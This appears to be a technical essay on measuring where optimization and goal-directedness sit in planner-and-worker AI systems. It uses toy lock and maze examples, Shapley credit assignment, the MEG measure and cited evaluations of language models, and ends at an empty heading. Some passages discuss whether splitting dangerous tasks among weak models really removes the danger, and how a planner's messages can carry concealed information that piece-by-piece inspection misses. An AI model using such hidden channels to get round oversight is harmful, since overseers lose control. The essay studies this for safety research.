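# Measuring where the optimization happens in an AI system of planner and workers

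## What optimization power is and how to credit it to a part

Optimization power measures how far a system has steered events. It is the improbability, in bits, of getting an outcome at least as good as the one reached by default. In an AI system made of several parts, we can also ask where the steering happened. Many systems built on language models now have a planner that breaks up a task and workers that carry out the pieces. A developer could use this arrangement for safety by cutting a dangerous task into pieces that each look harmless and giving them to models too weak to do much damage alone. This works if cutting up the task eliminates the hard search for the one dangerous result among a great many useless ones. But the danger remains if that search has only moved to the planner, to the communication between the parts, or back to the person who set the task.

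A composite system is an AI system made of several separately callable parts that work on one task. The planner (also called a coordinator or orchestrator) divides the task and assigns the pieces, and a worker (also called an executor or sub-agent) carries out an assigned piece. Selection pressure is any process that keeps some options and discards others. It can act while a system runs, as when a worker writes ten versions of a program and keeps the one that passes a test. It also acts earlier, during training, which favours some behaviours over others, and the finished model starts from the result. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) makes much the same distinction for human problem solvers, whose selectivity comes partly from trying paths and noting what happens, and partly from previous experience with similar problems. For example, a person who has opened a similar safe before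 will search less this time because of the earlier searching.

### Yudkowsky's measure

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the measure in a short essay. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks for two ingredients. One is a preference ordering, a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome when no optimization is going on. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

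OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the baseline probability. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the second best. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the baseline probability is 2/8, or one quarter, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that would have done as well, so 20 bits is about one chance in a million and 30 bits about one in a billion. Scores on independent tasks add up: a one-in-four result here and a one-in-eight result there make a one-in-32 result together, and 2 bits plus 3 bits is 5.

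The amount of optimization measured depends heavily on how outcomes are ranked. Thirty coin flips always produce some particular string, and under a ranking that puts that string first, the outcome is worth 30 bits. Anyone free to choose the ranking afterwards can therefore find a lot of optimization in noise. Yudkowsky answered that calling something an optimizer is justified only if stating its goal and its power shortens the description of everything that happens by more than the length of the statement. For a composite system, the safest course is to fix the ranking in advance from the task and use it for every part. Goal-directedness, or how well one can predict a part's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal, is a separate property with its own measure.

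Dovetail's glossary entry *Optimization* notes that researchers agree on neither a formal nor an intuitive definition of optimization. The entry uses "optimization power" to mean optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Here the term means total optimization in bits, as in the 2008 essay.

### The baseline problem

The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose a program's goal is to print the smallest whole number it can, so it prints 0. If the printer takes ten digits and the baseline is a random number of that length, the program scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66. The program is no more capable in the second case, and its score doubles only because the baseline includes more outcomes that are worse than 0.

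For language models, the choice of baseline matters just as much. Random typing is extremely unlikely to produce a working program a thousand characters long, but suppose an ordinary model asked for that program gets it right one time in sixteen. The program then represents thousands of bits measured against random typing, but only 4 bits measured against the ordinary model's first attempt. Both numbers are correct, but the large one includes everything that human programmers and the training process put into the model beforehand, while the small one counts only what a particular run added.

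Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its programmers did their optimization once, when they built it, but the program has to do a new search in every game. Where the optimization in a chess game happened therefore depends on whether we count from the start of the game or from the start of the programming.

Another difficulty is that a ranking gives only the order of outcomes, so the second-best outcome could be nearly as good as the best or nearly worthless. Including utilities, numbers for how much better one outcome is than another, would capture the difference, but utilities have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by three, or adding ten to each, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the weather unchanged. A measure of optimization should also stay the same under such changes, but the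 obvious candidates don't. One candidate is the percentage gain in expected utility. A rise from 2 to 4 is a gain of 100 percent, but if ten is added to every utility, the same rise is from 12 to 14, a gain of about 17 percent.

Measuring every utility relative to the worst outcome fixes that problem, but it lets an impossible outcome change the score. Suppose eight equally likely outcomes have utilities 0 to 7, and a system reaches the one worth 6. In the baseline, outcomes at least that good supply 13 of the 28 units of utility, so the system scores log₂(28/13), or 1.1 bits. If we add a ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening, the same achievement scores 2.0 bits.

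These failures reflect a general result. Suppose we want a measure that is continuous, is unaffected by rescaling, is zero when expected utility has not changed, always rises with expected utility, and averages in the ordinary way over uncertain outcomes. The only such measures are expected utility itself in some choice of units, so they tell us nothing new. The plain version based on rankings avoids this problem but is coarse. The coarseness doesn't matter in the example below, because a lock is either open or shut.

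### A lock with four dials

The example is constructed so that every number can be worked out by hand. It is based on a safe in Simon's essay with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A blind search would take fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred, because a burglar can set the dials one at a time. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had called this "selection by components".

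A smaller lock has a 20-bit code, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible codes. Its four dials have 32 settings each, so each dial accounts for 5 bits, and each clicks when set correctly. A planner assigns one dial to each of four workers. Each worker needs at most 32 tries to find the right setting, so together they open the lock in at most 128 tries.

To work out which part did the optimization, we have to ask what would happen without each part. Removing a part, or replacing it with something trivial, is called an ablation. To ablate the workers' search, suppose a mechanical hand sets the dials to whatever the planner specifies and leaves the rest at random. This planner specifies no settings, so the result is one blind guess. To ablate the planner, suppose the workers don't know to take a dial each, so they use their 128 tries on whole codes and notice only whether the lock opens. The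 score for each set of parts is log₂(success probability / 2⁻²⁰), the logarithm of how many times more likely success is than with one blind guess.

| Parts present | Chance of opening | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2⁻²⁰ | 0 |
| Planner alone | 2⁻²⁰ | 0 |
| Workers alone | 128 × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹³ | 7 |
| Planner and workers | 1 | 20 |

This score slightly extends Yudkowsky's measure, since his formula applies to an outcome that has happened and the workers alone usually fail. One could instead average the bits they deliver, which are 20 bits once in 8,192 attempts and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.002 bits. That measure is also sensible, and it would change the credit below to very nearly 10 bits each. The logarithm of the success probability better reflects partial progress, such as when the workers make success 128 times likelier but still rarely open the lock.

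### Dividing 20 bits between two parts

Removing the planner lowers the score from 20 bits to 7, a loss of 13, and removing the workers' search lowers it from 20 to 0, a loss of 20. The two losses add up to 33 bits, more than the 20 the whole system scored. This happens because most of the achievement needs both parts and is lost when either is removed, so ablation counts it twice.

The amount it counts twice is the interaction term, meaning what the parts achieve together beyond the sum of what each achieves alone. Here that is 20 − 0 − 7 = 13 bits. (Synergy, which is information about a result that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone, is a related idea but a different quantity.)

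It may not be possible to credit the 13 bits to either the planner or the workers. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) illustrates the problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, their contributions can be measured by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only makes mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick says nothing sensible about who built how much of the wall. Lewontin, a geneticist, was criticizing the habit of dividing human traits into a share for genes and a share for environment, but the planner and the workers are like the second pair of men because they do different jobs.

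A division is still possible if one adopts a rule for it, and the usual choice is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Add the parts one at a time, write down how much each raises the score when it arrives, and average over all the orders in which they could arrive. For n parts, with v(S) the score of a set S, part i receives

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

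where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. With two parts there are only two orders. If the planner comes first it adds 0 and the workers then add 20. If the workers come first they add 7 and the planner then adds 13. The planner's average is (0 + 13)/2 = 6.5 bits and the workers' is (20 + 7)/2 = 13.5. These do sum to 20. Each part has received what it achieves alone plus half of the interaction term, and the half comes from a principle of equal treatment. No measurement of the lock could have produced it.

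A planner that achieves nothing alone can still receive a third of the credit. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which proposes Shapley values as a training signal for teams of language models, describes the same pattern in a system with a planner, a database agent and an analyst. The planner retrieves nothing itself but receives credit because it makes effective queries possible.

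*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports results that contain an interaction term, from training a planner and its workers with rewards based on Shapley values. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several lookups, baseline accuracy was 47.00 percent. Crediting only the planner during training raised it to 47.60, crediting only the workers to 48.00, and crediting both to 50.76. The separate gains add up to 1.6 points and the joint gain is 3.76, so the interaction is 2.16 points, more than half of the joint gain. However, the experiment varied only the rewards and kept the planner and workers present throughout. The interaction therefore reflects selection pressure in training and doesn't show how much the two roles depend on each other while the system runs.

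All of these figures depend on the comparison as well as on the parts. Lewontin calls the analysis of variance a local analysis because its result holds for the particular population sampled and can change when the mix of genes or environments does. Similarly, if the workers in the lock example are allowed 131,072 whole-code guesses in the planner's absence, instead of 128, they reach 17 bits alone. The planner's Shapley value then falls from 6.5 to 1.5, even though the planner does the same thing as before.

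The credit a part gets depends just as much on what replaces it in the comparison. The example assumed that without a planner the workers receive no instructions. If each worker instead receives a fixed instruction to take the dial with its own number, the lock opens every time, and by that comparison the planner contributes nothing. I find it hard to call either comparison wrong.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, faced the same problem with real agents. They split an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and ran all 16 combinations in which each module used either a weak default model (Llama 3 8B) or a stronger test model. On mathematics problems, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all four modules raised success from 18.0 to 83.4 percent. By Shapley value, action accounted for 44.2 points of that gain, reasoning for 13.1, reflection for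 4.2 and planning for only 3.8. Because the default model also wrote plans, the planning figure measures the gain from better plans, not the value of having a plan at all. Repeating a robot task with a different default model changed the absolute values. The ranking of test models held up fairly well for reasoning, where 92 percent of pairs kept their order, and less well for planning, where 72 percent did.

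The planner's share also depends on which parts are counted. If the four workers are counted separately, with 32 tries each, instead of as a block, the planner's share of the lock drops from 6.5 bits to about 5.1. It also drops if the clicks, which the lock's designer built in, are counted as a third contributor. Without clicks, the planner and workers together have 128 blind guesses and score 7 bits, the same as the workers alone. The three-way split therefore gives 4.3 bits to the planner, 4.3 to the clicks and 11.3 to the workers. The designer gets as much credit as the planner, but the two-part analysis had assigned all of the designer's credit to the planner and workers.

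Ablation has further practical problems with real language models. The number of combinations doubles with every part, so a planner with nineteen workers has about a million. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, add that removing one agent changes the conversation, because the agents downstream read different text and respond differently. The same set of agents can also have different effects in a different order. Their alternative takes the record of a single run, has a language model trace which statement came from which earlier statement, and computes Shapley values from that web of support. On a medical question-answering system with three agents, it needed 85.7 percent fewer model calls than testing every combination, and ranked the contributions similarly (a rank correlation of 0.81). The tracing depends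 on the judgement of the model that does it, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that there is one true web to recover. The method also works only on what the agents wrote down, so it misses any options a planner considered but did not write out.

### A planner that already has the code

If the planner instead had the code from the start and told each worker which setting to use, the lock would still open and the outcome would still be worth 20 bits. Without the planner, the workers would still fall back on 128 blind guesses, worth 7 bits. An investigator who only removed the planner would measure a loss of 13 bits in both cases and could not tell them apart.

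Removing the workers' search does distinguish them. The mechanical hand can now set the dials as instructed, so the planner scores 20 bits and the loss is zero.

| | Planner only divides the lock | Planner already has the code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the planner | 13 | 13 |
| Loss without the workers' search | 20 | 0 |
| Planner's Shapley value | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Workers' Shapley value | 13.5 | 3.5 |
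| Interaction term | 13 | −7 |
| Bits about the code in the planner's messages | 0 | 20 |

The interaction term has turned negative because the parts now duplicate each other. The workers' guessing, which contributes 7 bits on its own, adds nothing once the code is available. The workers still get a Shapley value of 3.5 bits, even though their search made no difference to this run, because the Shapley value credits them for what they would have done without the planner. That is a strange thing to credit if the aim is to find where the search took place.

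The last row of the table is closer to that aim. A planner that only divides the lock sends the same four messages whatever the code is, so its messages carry no information about the code. A planner that has the code sends four settings of 5 bits each. This information is worth counting because it limits how much a controller can achieve. Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's uncertainty (entropy) by at most one bit more than it could have managed blind. Their simplest case is a switch in an unknown position that a controller can flip or leave alone. Flipping it blind leaves the position unknown, but with one bit of information about the position, the controller can put the switch in a chosen position.

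The lock is a larger version of that switch. Turning a dial blindly doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how far it is from the right setting, so whatever turns the dials needs 20 bits of information about the code. In the original example the workers get these bits from the clicks, 5 bits each, and in the new one they get them from the planner's messages. The two sources can also be combined. If the planner narrows each dial down to four settings, it supplies 3 bits per dial, 12 in all, and the workers get the other 8 from the clicks in at most 16 tries.

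Counting bits gives a test for this. A message of m bits can make a correct guess at most 2ᵐ times more likely, and 128 guesses add at most another 7 bits. So if workers with 128 guesses and no clicks open the lock every time, the planner must have sent them at least 13 bits about the code, even if its messages seemed unrelated to it. A planner that can only assign one dial to each worker can still send up to 4.6 bits, because it has 24 assignments to choose from.

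One message is not enough to apply the test, since "set the dial to 17" could be knowledge or a lucky guess. An investigator has to change the code many times and check whether the messages change with it. If they do, the planner contains the code, but the test doesn't show how it got there. An earlier search found it, perhaps during training or when a person wrote the planner's instructions, and the bits of optimization belong to that search.

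### A lock whose grouping is hidden

Dividing the lock has been easy so far because its four dials are visible. Another version of the lock has 20 switches in a row instead of dials. The switches still form four groups of five, but nothing on the lock shows which switches belong together. The planner has to propose a complete grouping, and only the right grouping makes each group click when its five switches are correct.

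There are 488,864,376 ways to sort 20 switches into four groups of five (20! / (5!⁴ × 4!)). Picking the right one takes 28.9 bits, more than the 20 bits needed to pick the code. A planner with no information about the grouping would do better to ignore the clicks and try codes directly, since there are only about a million codes and each wrong grouping can use up 128 tries before the workers give up on it. If a planner produces the right grouping on its first attempt, the selection almost certainly happened before the run began.

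None of this appears in the earlier accounts. The planner with the right grouping still scores 0 bits alone, the workers still score 7, and together they still score 20, so the planner's Shapley value is 6.5 bits, as it was for the visible dials. Its messages still carry no information about the code, but they carry 28.9 bits about how the lock is wired. An investigator who counted only information about the final answer would miss those bits. To count them, the investigator can treat the grouping as a separate outcome with its own baseline. The planner's choice scores 28.9 bits against a random grouping. If the task description already gave the grouping away, the choice scores 0 and the credit goes to whoever wrote the description.

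Designers have long treated dividing a problem as a problem in itself. According to an article in Buildings and Cities, Christopher Alexander's book on architectural design, *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), relied partly on a computer technique for dividing complex systems into subsystems. Such a technique works only if the system has some structure. Simon thought most complex systems do because they are "nearly decomposable", meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them, so the groups can be identified from the pattern of interactions.

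How much this helps depends on the feedback available along the way. Suppose the lock clicked for any correct group of five switches in its correct setting, even if the rest of the grouping was wrong. A searcher could take one switch and go through its 3,876 possible sets of four companions, trying 32 settings for each. The next unplaced switch would have 1,001 possible sets, the one after that 126, and the last five switches would form the remaining group. Finding the grouping and the code together would therefore take at most 160,128 tries, less than a sixth of the number of codes. The grouping is as improbable as before, at 28.9 bits, but weak workers could now find it by trying the possibilities one by one. The dispute over splitting hard design tasks among weak models is partly about whether those tasks give that kind of partial confirmation.

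## Goal-directedness of a planner and a worker in a small maze

Two workers can have the same optimization power but differ in goal-directedness. For example, both could set the same dials on a lock in the same order, one because it is trying to open the lock and the other because it follows whatever instructions it receives. This difference matters for safety because, if the planner stopped cooperating, the first worker might look for another way in, while the second would not.

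*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this property, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

### Scoring a single mouse

In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right, and the mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

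The decision variable is the direction the mouse moves, and the target variable is whether it gets the cheese. The hypothesis is that the mouse optimizes a utility of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

Next, we work out what behaviour that hypothesis predicts. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each choice in each situation. For every level of success the mouse could reach, we take the most random policy that reaches it (the one with maximum entropy), because a less random one would include habits that the goal doesn't explain. We include every level of success so that a clumsy mouse can still count as pursuing the cheese. With a single decision, the probability of a choice under these policies is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the mouse is equally likely to go in either direction, and as β grows it picks the better direction more reliably.

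Finally, we find the policy in this set that best predicts what the mouse really does, and compare its predictions with those of a coin flip:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(choice | what the part observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the actual policy, π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies, n is the number of options at each decision, and the sum runs over the decisions. E is the average over what happens when the part follows π. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat (one bit is 0.69 nats).

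If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best predictor has β = log 2, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and ½ and so gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. A coin flip gets −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a mouse's score could be given a minus sign, but leave this out for simplicity.

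Rescaling the utilities does not affect the measure of goal-directedness, though it distorted the utility-based measures of optimization power. This is because doubling every utility halves the best-fitting β and leaves the policies unchanged.

The score depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues also computed MEG for optimal policies with goals of different sizes, on a grid of four rows and ten columns with a cliff along the top. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 21.4 when it was two squares, and below 19 when it was three or four. More policies do well on a larger, easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that anything was aiming at it.

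### Splitting the mouse in two

To apply this to a composite system, we can construct an example by dividing the mouse into a planner and a worker. The planner sees the cheese and sends one word, "left" or "right". The worker can't see the cheese and moves in the direction the planner names. Together they find the cheese every time. Choosing a direction by coin flip would find it half the time, so finding it counts as exactly 1 bit of optimization power.

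To score the planner alone, we treat its message as the decision and the worker, which always follows the message, as part of the environment. The system gets the cheese only if the planner names the correct side, so the planner faces the same choice as the undivided mouse. It always names the correct side and therefore scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. To score the worker alone, we hold the planner fixed. The worker then gets the cheese only if it moves as told, which it always does, so it also scores 0.69 nats.

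The planner and worker together make two decisions. The pair's actual policy is one of the maximum-entropy policies for perfect success, and it predicts both decisions with certainty, which gives a log probability of 0. Two coin flips give a log probability of −1.39, so the pair scores 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. The pair would also find the cheese every time if the planner always named the wrong side and the worker always went to the other one. This alternative policy doesn't lower the score, because the formula uses the policy that best predicts the pair's decisions.

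The pair now scores 2 bits for a 1-bit achievement. The second bit appears only because there are two choices to predict instead of one. If we added eight messengers between the planner and the worker, each repeating the word to the next, the joint score would rise to 10 bits (6.9 nats), but the mouse would still find the same cheese. Ablation gives a different result, because replacing either the planner or the worker with a coin flip lowers the success rate to one half and loses the whole bit. The Shapley value therefore gives each of them half a bit.

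Suppose next that the worker obeys only 80 percent of the time. Naming the correct side now brings the cheese 80 percent of the time, but it is still the better choice. The planner still makes that choice every time, so its score remains 0.69.

| | Worker always obeys | Worker obeys 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the cheese | 100% | 80% |
| Planner's score in nats | 0.69 | 0.69 |
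| Worker's score in nats | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Joint score in nats | 1.39 | 0.74 |

In the second column, the separate scores add up to 0.88, which is more than the joint score. A pair reaches a given level of success most randomly when both parts make mistakes equally often, and the best-fitting policy has each part choosing correctly 90 percent of the time. In this pair the worker makes all the mistakes, so the best-fitting policy predicts the pair's choices less well.

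The planner's score would still be 0.69 if the worker obeyed 51 percent of the time. At 50 percent it would drop to zero, even though the planner behaved the same way, because its message would no longer affect the chance of finding the cheese. Each score measures the evidence that one part's choices are aimed at finding the cheese, given how the other part behaves, so the scores can't be shares of a total.

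### When the worker only sees a subtask

Workers in real systems often have no direct contact with the final outcome. They return a result, and other parts use it. MacDermott and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to this arrangement. It uses a version of the score for cases where we know the target variable but not the utility function, which takes the highest MEG for any utility function over the target's values. Suppose a subtask's result Z screens the worker's decision D off from the final outcome T, meaning that once we know Z, the worker's choice tells us nothing more about T. Then

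MEG toward T ≤ MEG toward Z.

The worker must look at least as directed at the subtask as at the outcome. The proof assigns each subtask result the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility whether we score it by subtask results or by outcomes. So every maximum-entropy policy for the outcome is also one for the subtask, and the best predictor among the subtask's policies must be at least as good as the best among the outcome's. MacDermott and colleagues call the subtask a pseudo-terminal goal, because a goal the agent pursues only as a means looks the same as one it pursues for its own sake.

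In the maze, the theorem's screening-off condition holds if the subtask result Z includes both the planner's message and the worker's final position. The worker then scores 0.69 for ending up where it was told to go. If Z is the position alone, the worker scores 0 toward Z and 0.69 toward the cheese. It scores 0 because it ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, so no preference over positions predicts its moves better than a coin flip. These scores are in the reverse of the order the theorem requires, but they don't contradict it, because position alone doesn't screen the worker off. The worker's move also carries information about where the cheese is, through the planner's message.

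The two scores can also differ. If the planner sends words at random and the worker obeys them, the worker still scores 0.69 toward the subtask but 0 toward the cheese, because nothing it does with a random word changes its chances of reaching the cheese. A high score on a subtask is therefore no evidence that a worker is pursuing the outcome. A low score would be more informative, because it limits how directed toward the outcome the worker can look. This limit holds only if the subtask result captures every way the worker can affect the outcome. If a worker can also write to a file that the planner reads later, the file has to be part of Z.

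### Reversing the floor

In the ordinary maze, a worker that wants the cheese makes the same moves as one that merely obeys, so no score based on those moves can distinguish them, and an investigator has to change something. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of change to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper's example is a mouse that moves on ice and slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would start choosing the opposite direction.

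The method changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether a part's policy changes in response. Two such changes can distinguish three kinds of worker in the split maze. The first reverses the floor, so that a step to the left carries the worker to the right. The second makes the planner name the wrong side every time. In both cases, the worker gets enough practice runs to learn what has changed.

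| What the worker does | Floor reversed | Planner's words reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the command as a movement | No change | No change |
| Tries to reach the place named | Steps the other way | No change |
| Tries to reach the cheese | Steps the other way | Disobeys |

All three workers score 0.69 for goal-directedness toward the cheese in the ordinary maze. The planner has to keep its old rule while the floor is reversed. Otherwise, it could swap its words, and even the simple relay would find the cheese again.

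MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying MEG to data from interventions like these, because their score's main weakness is that it may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. In the maze, this works only if we add the minus sign they left out. After the floor is reversed, the relay misses the cheese every time, and without the minus sign this perfect avoidance scores 0.69, the same as perfect pursuit.

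Kenton and colleagues analyse a pair of parts similar to the planner and the relay. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. If the world changes but the critic's estimates stay fixed, the actor behaves as before, because it responds only to the critic. The critic does respond to changes in the world, because its estimates have to match the rewards. Viewed as a single unit, the two form an agent that tries to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues warn that a plausible-looking diagram with the critic as the only agent leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. Examining any system's parts one at a time could hide an aim of the whole in the same way.

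The method has trouble telling apart agents that share a goal. When a human and a robot have the same goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent, and it would presumably do the same with a planner and a worker whose shared goal is to reach the cheese. The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model.

Many trained systems can't adapt unless someone retrains them. Kenton and colleagues accept that, by their definition, a thermostat is not an agent but a thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently for a different heater. The same is true of a policy whose training has ended. A language model sometimes adapts when its prompt describes a change, in which case the worker does the adapting. If it adapts only after retraining, the adaptation comes from selection pressure in training.

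### Language models that stop measuring

MEG and the intervention test both have difficulty with incompetence. A worker that fails to reach the cheese may not be trying, or it may not be able to find the way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

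goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

For example, suppose a model would build a 15 cm tower by choosing at random and an 18 cm tower by fully using its abilities. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores two thirds. A weak model can get the full score by fully using the abilities it has.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the abilities from subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with an error of about 10 percent each time. In a separate test, the same model only had to estimate the height of one block. They used the errors from that test to simulate 10,000 choices of blocks and calculate the height the model should have reached. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers as nearly equal in height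 as possible, in some versions with random disturbances and distracting passages from Wikipedia. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something about the model as well as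 the task.

The forum post *GDM paper* interprets the same results differently. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 percent and GPT-4 above 70 percent, and describes the measure as mostly saturated. Both interpretations fit the data, but a test on which models from early 2025 scored near the maximum is of little use for measuring later ones. The post also notes that the method needs tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks, and that overall performance must be calculable from performance on those subtasks.

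One of Everitt and colleagues' control experiments may matter more for a composite system than the scores do. To check that long conversations weren't causing the shortfall, they led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves. So a planner that only hands out the next step, without adding information about the blocks, can improve the result. In an ablation, that improvement would count as the planner's, even though the worker already had every ability it needed.

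Another way to tell whether a model lacks ability or lacks a goal is to examine its internal activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes to a goal square. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze from its activations, then compared its wrong moves with that map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Some of those matches must be luck, since a square can have more than one best move. Altering the activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so Arghal and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the internal map causes them. Still, many of the errors look like those of a system that consistently pursues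 the goal but represents the maze inaccurately.

When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. They suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. If so, that association, which came from neither the instruction nor the maze, partly directed those moves.

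### Whether any of this is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of their cases concern goals that behaviour can't affect. If there is no cheese in the maze, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement is as good as any other and looks the same as optimal movement. MEG reasonably scores these cases zero, because all policies have the same expected utility and the only maximum-entropy policy is the uniformly random one. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every behaviour then ties at the maximum possible score. This is true, but it doesn't seem to be a serious objection, since that maximum is zero.

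Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this cheese or any cheese, now or later, for itself or to stop another mouse from having it. Each goal can be made more specific by adding another condition, and behaviour alone often fits both versions, as it did for the three workers in the table above. Interventions separated those three, but identifying a worker that wants the cheese only on weekdays would require another experiment, and there would always be more conditions to test.

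Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take too many forms inside a network for a probe to recognize. This is thin evidence for such a broad claim, because the classifier was given only raw weights. Arghal and colleagues used activations instead and could recover the approximate location of the goal square, though representing the square's location is different from having the goal of reaching it.

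These cases rest on an argument about the basis of MEG, which is Dennett's view that ascribing a goal to a system is justified whenever it helps predict what the system does. If that view is right, several different ascriptions can be justified at once, and a MEG score describes how well a model fits a system rather than a goal the system has independently of any model.

MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded much of this, saying that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score toward its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. A policy can also score low because the chosen variables omit the one it was pursuing. They recommend reading MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and they warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.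 They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores when circumstances change, and that methods based on a network's internal workings might eventually do better.

They don't concede that the result is arbitrary once the choices have been made. Anyone who does the calculation for the planner with the same decisions, target and environment gets 0.69. Rajcic and Søgaard don't dispute the arithmetic, and they are open to using such measures as practical heuristics if researchers state the assumptions prominently and keep to suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. Their argument defeats the claim that a worker simply has a certain amount of goal-directedness, but it still allows researchers to compare two workers on the same declared variables.

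The case of the two mice is the most relevant to composite systems. Both mice can smell a piece of cheese, and they watch each other and decide at the same moment where to go. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and the usual way of calculating probabilities along the arrows no longer works. Game theory has methods for such problems, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Even if one mouse moves first, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell.

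The loop is less of a problem for most planners and workers, because their messages come one after another and the diagram can show each as a separate step. MEG scores one part against the observed behaviour of the other, so it can be calculated without solving the game. But the score then depends on the particular partner. In the split maze, a planner that always names the wrong side and a worker that always does the opposite would each score 0.69 in their own pair. The same worker would miss the cheese every time if it were paired with a planner that always names the correct side.

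## Swapping strong and weak models between planner and worker

A role swap replaces the model in one role of a composite system with a stronger or weaker one and leaves the other roles unchanged. It is easier than an ablation because the system still runs with a poor planner, whereas removing the planner usually means redesigning the system. Yang and colleagues' comparison of planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules was a role swap. Researchers have since tried many pairings of one planner and one worker, and have reached different conclusions about which role matters more.

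### The AgentCARD benchmark

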